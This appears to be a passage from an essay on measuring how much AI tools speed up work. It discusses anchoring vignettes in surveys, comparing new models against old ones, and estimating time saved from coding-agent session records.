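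Anchoring vignettes help to detect a shift in standards. These are short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. For example:

*Priya fixed 20 bugs last month. Each took her two hours with AI and would have taken three without it. She also spent an hour building a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand, and nobody has opened it. How many times more productive does AI make her?*

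Respondents who count the dashboard should answer about 2.4× (100 hours ÷ 41), and those who ignore the time it would have taken by hand should answer about 1.5×. Priya's case is the same in both polls, so if the median answer rises from 1.5× to 2.4×, the respondents' standards have changed. Her gain would appear to have nearly tripled, from 50% to 140%. If people judge their own work in the same way, they now exaggerate their own gains by nearly three times as much as before. Correcting for this would change a reported doubling time of 2 months, measured over seven months, to about 3.5 months.

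The correction works only if respondents apply the same standard to Priya as to themselves. It also cannot reveal the error behind METR's perception gap, because the vignette states how long Priya's work would have taken without AI. Respondents have to guess that time for their own work, and their guesses may get worse as they do less by hand.

Only a comparison with measured uplift can test that guess. To learn whether the exaggeration is growing, a company would have to run trials at two different dates and ask the participants for their own estimates each time. A small trial once a year could calibrate the polls in between.

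Trials without AI are becoming harder to run, and comparing a new model with an old one is an easier alternative. In METR's pilot with a fixed research task, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. But we can't calculate how much the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) grew unless we know the old model's uplift over working without AI. If the old model's uplift was 1.3×, the new one's is 2.34×, and the gain has grown 4.5-fold. If it was 2×, the new one's is 3.6×, and the gain has grown only 2.6-fold. A company that used such comparisons would still need an occasional trial without AI to establish the baseline uplift.

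METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) proposes session records as a cheaper alternative to trials. A company could rerun the analysis every few months, using the same model to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand so that the method of estimation doesn't change. Overestimating the hours by a constant factor would still distort the growth rate of the gain, because the factor multiplies uplift rather than the gain. The company could correct this by having people do a random sample of the tasks by hand and comparing their times with the model's estimates.
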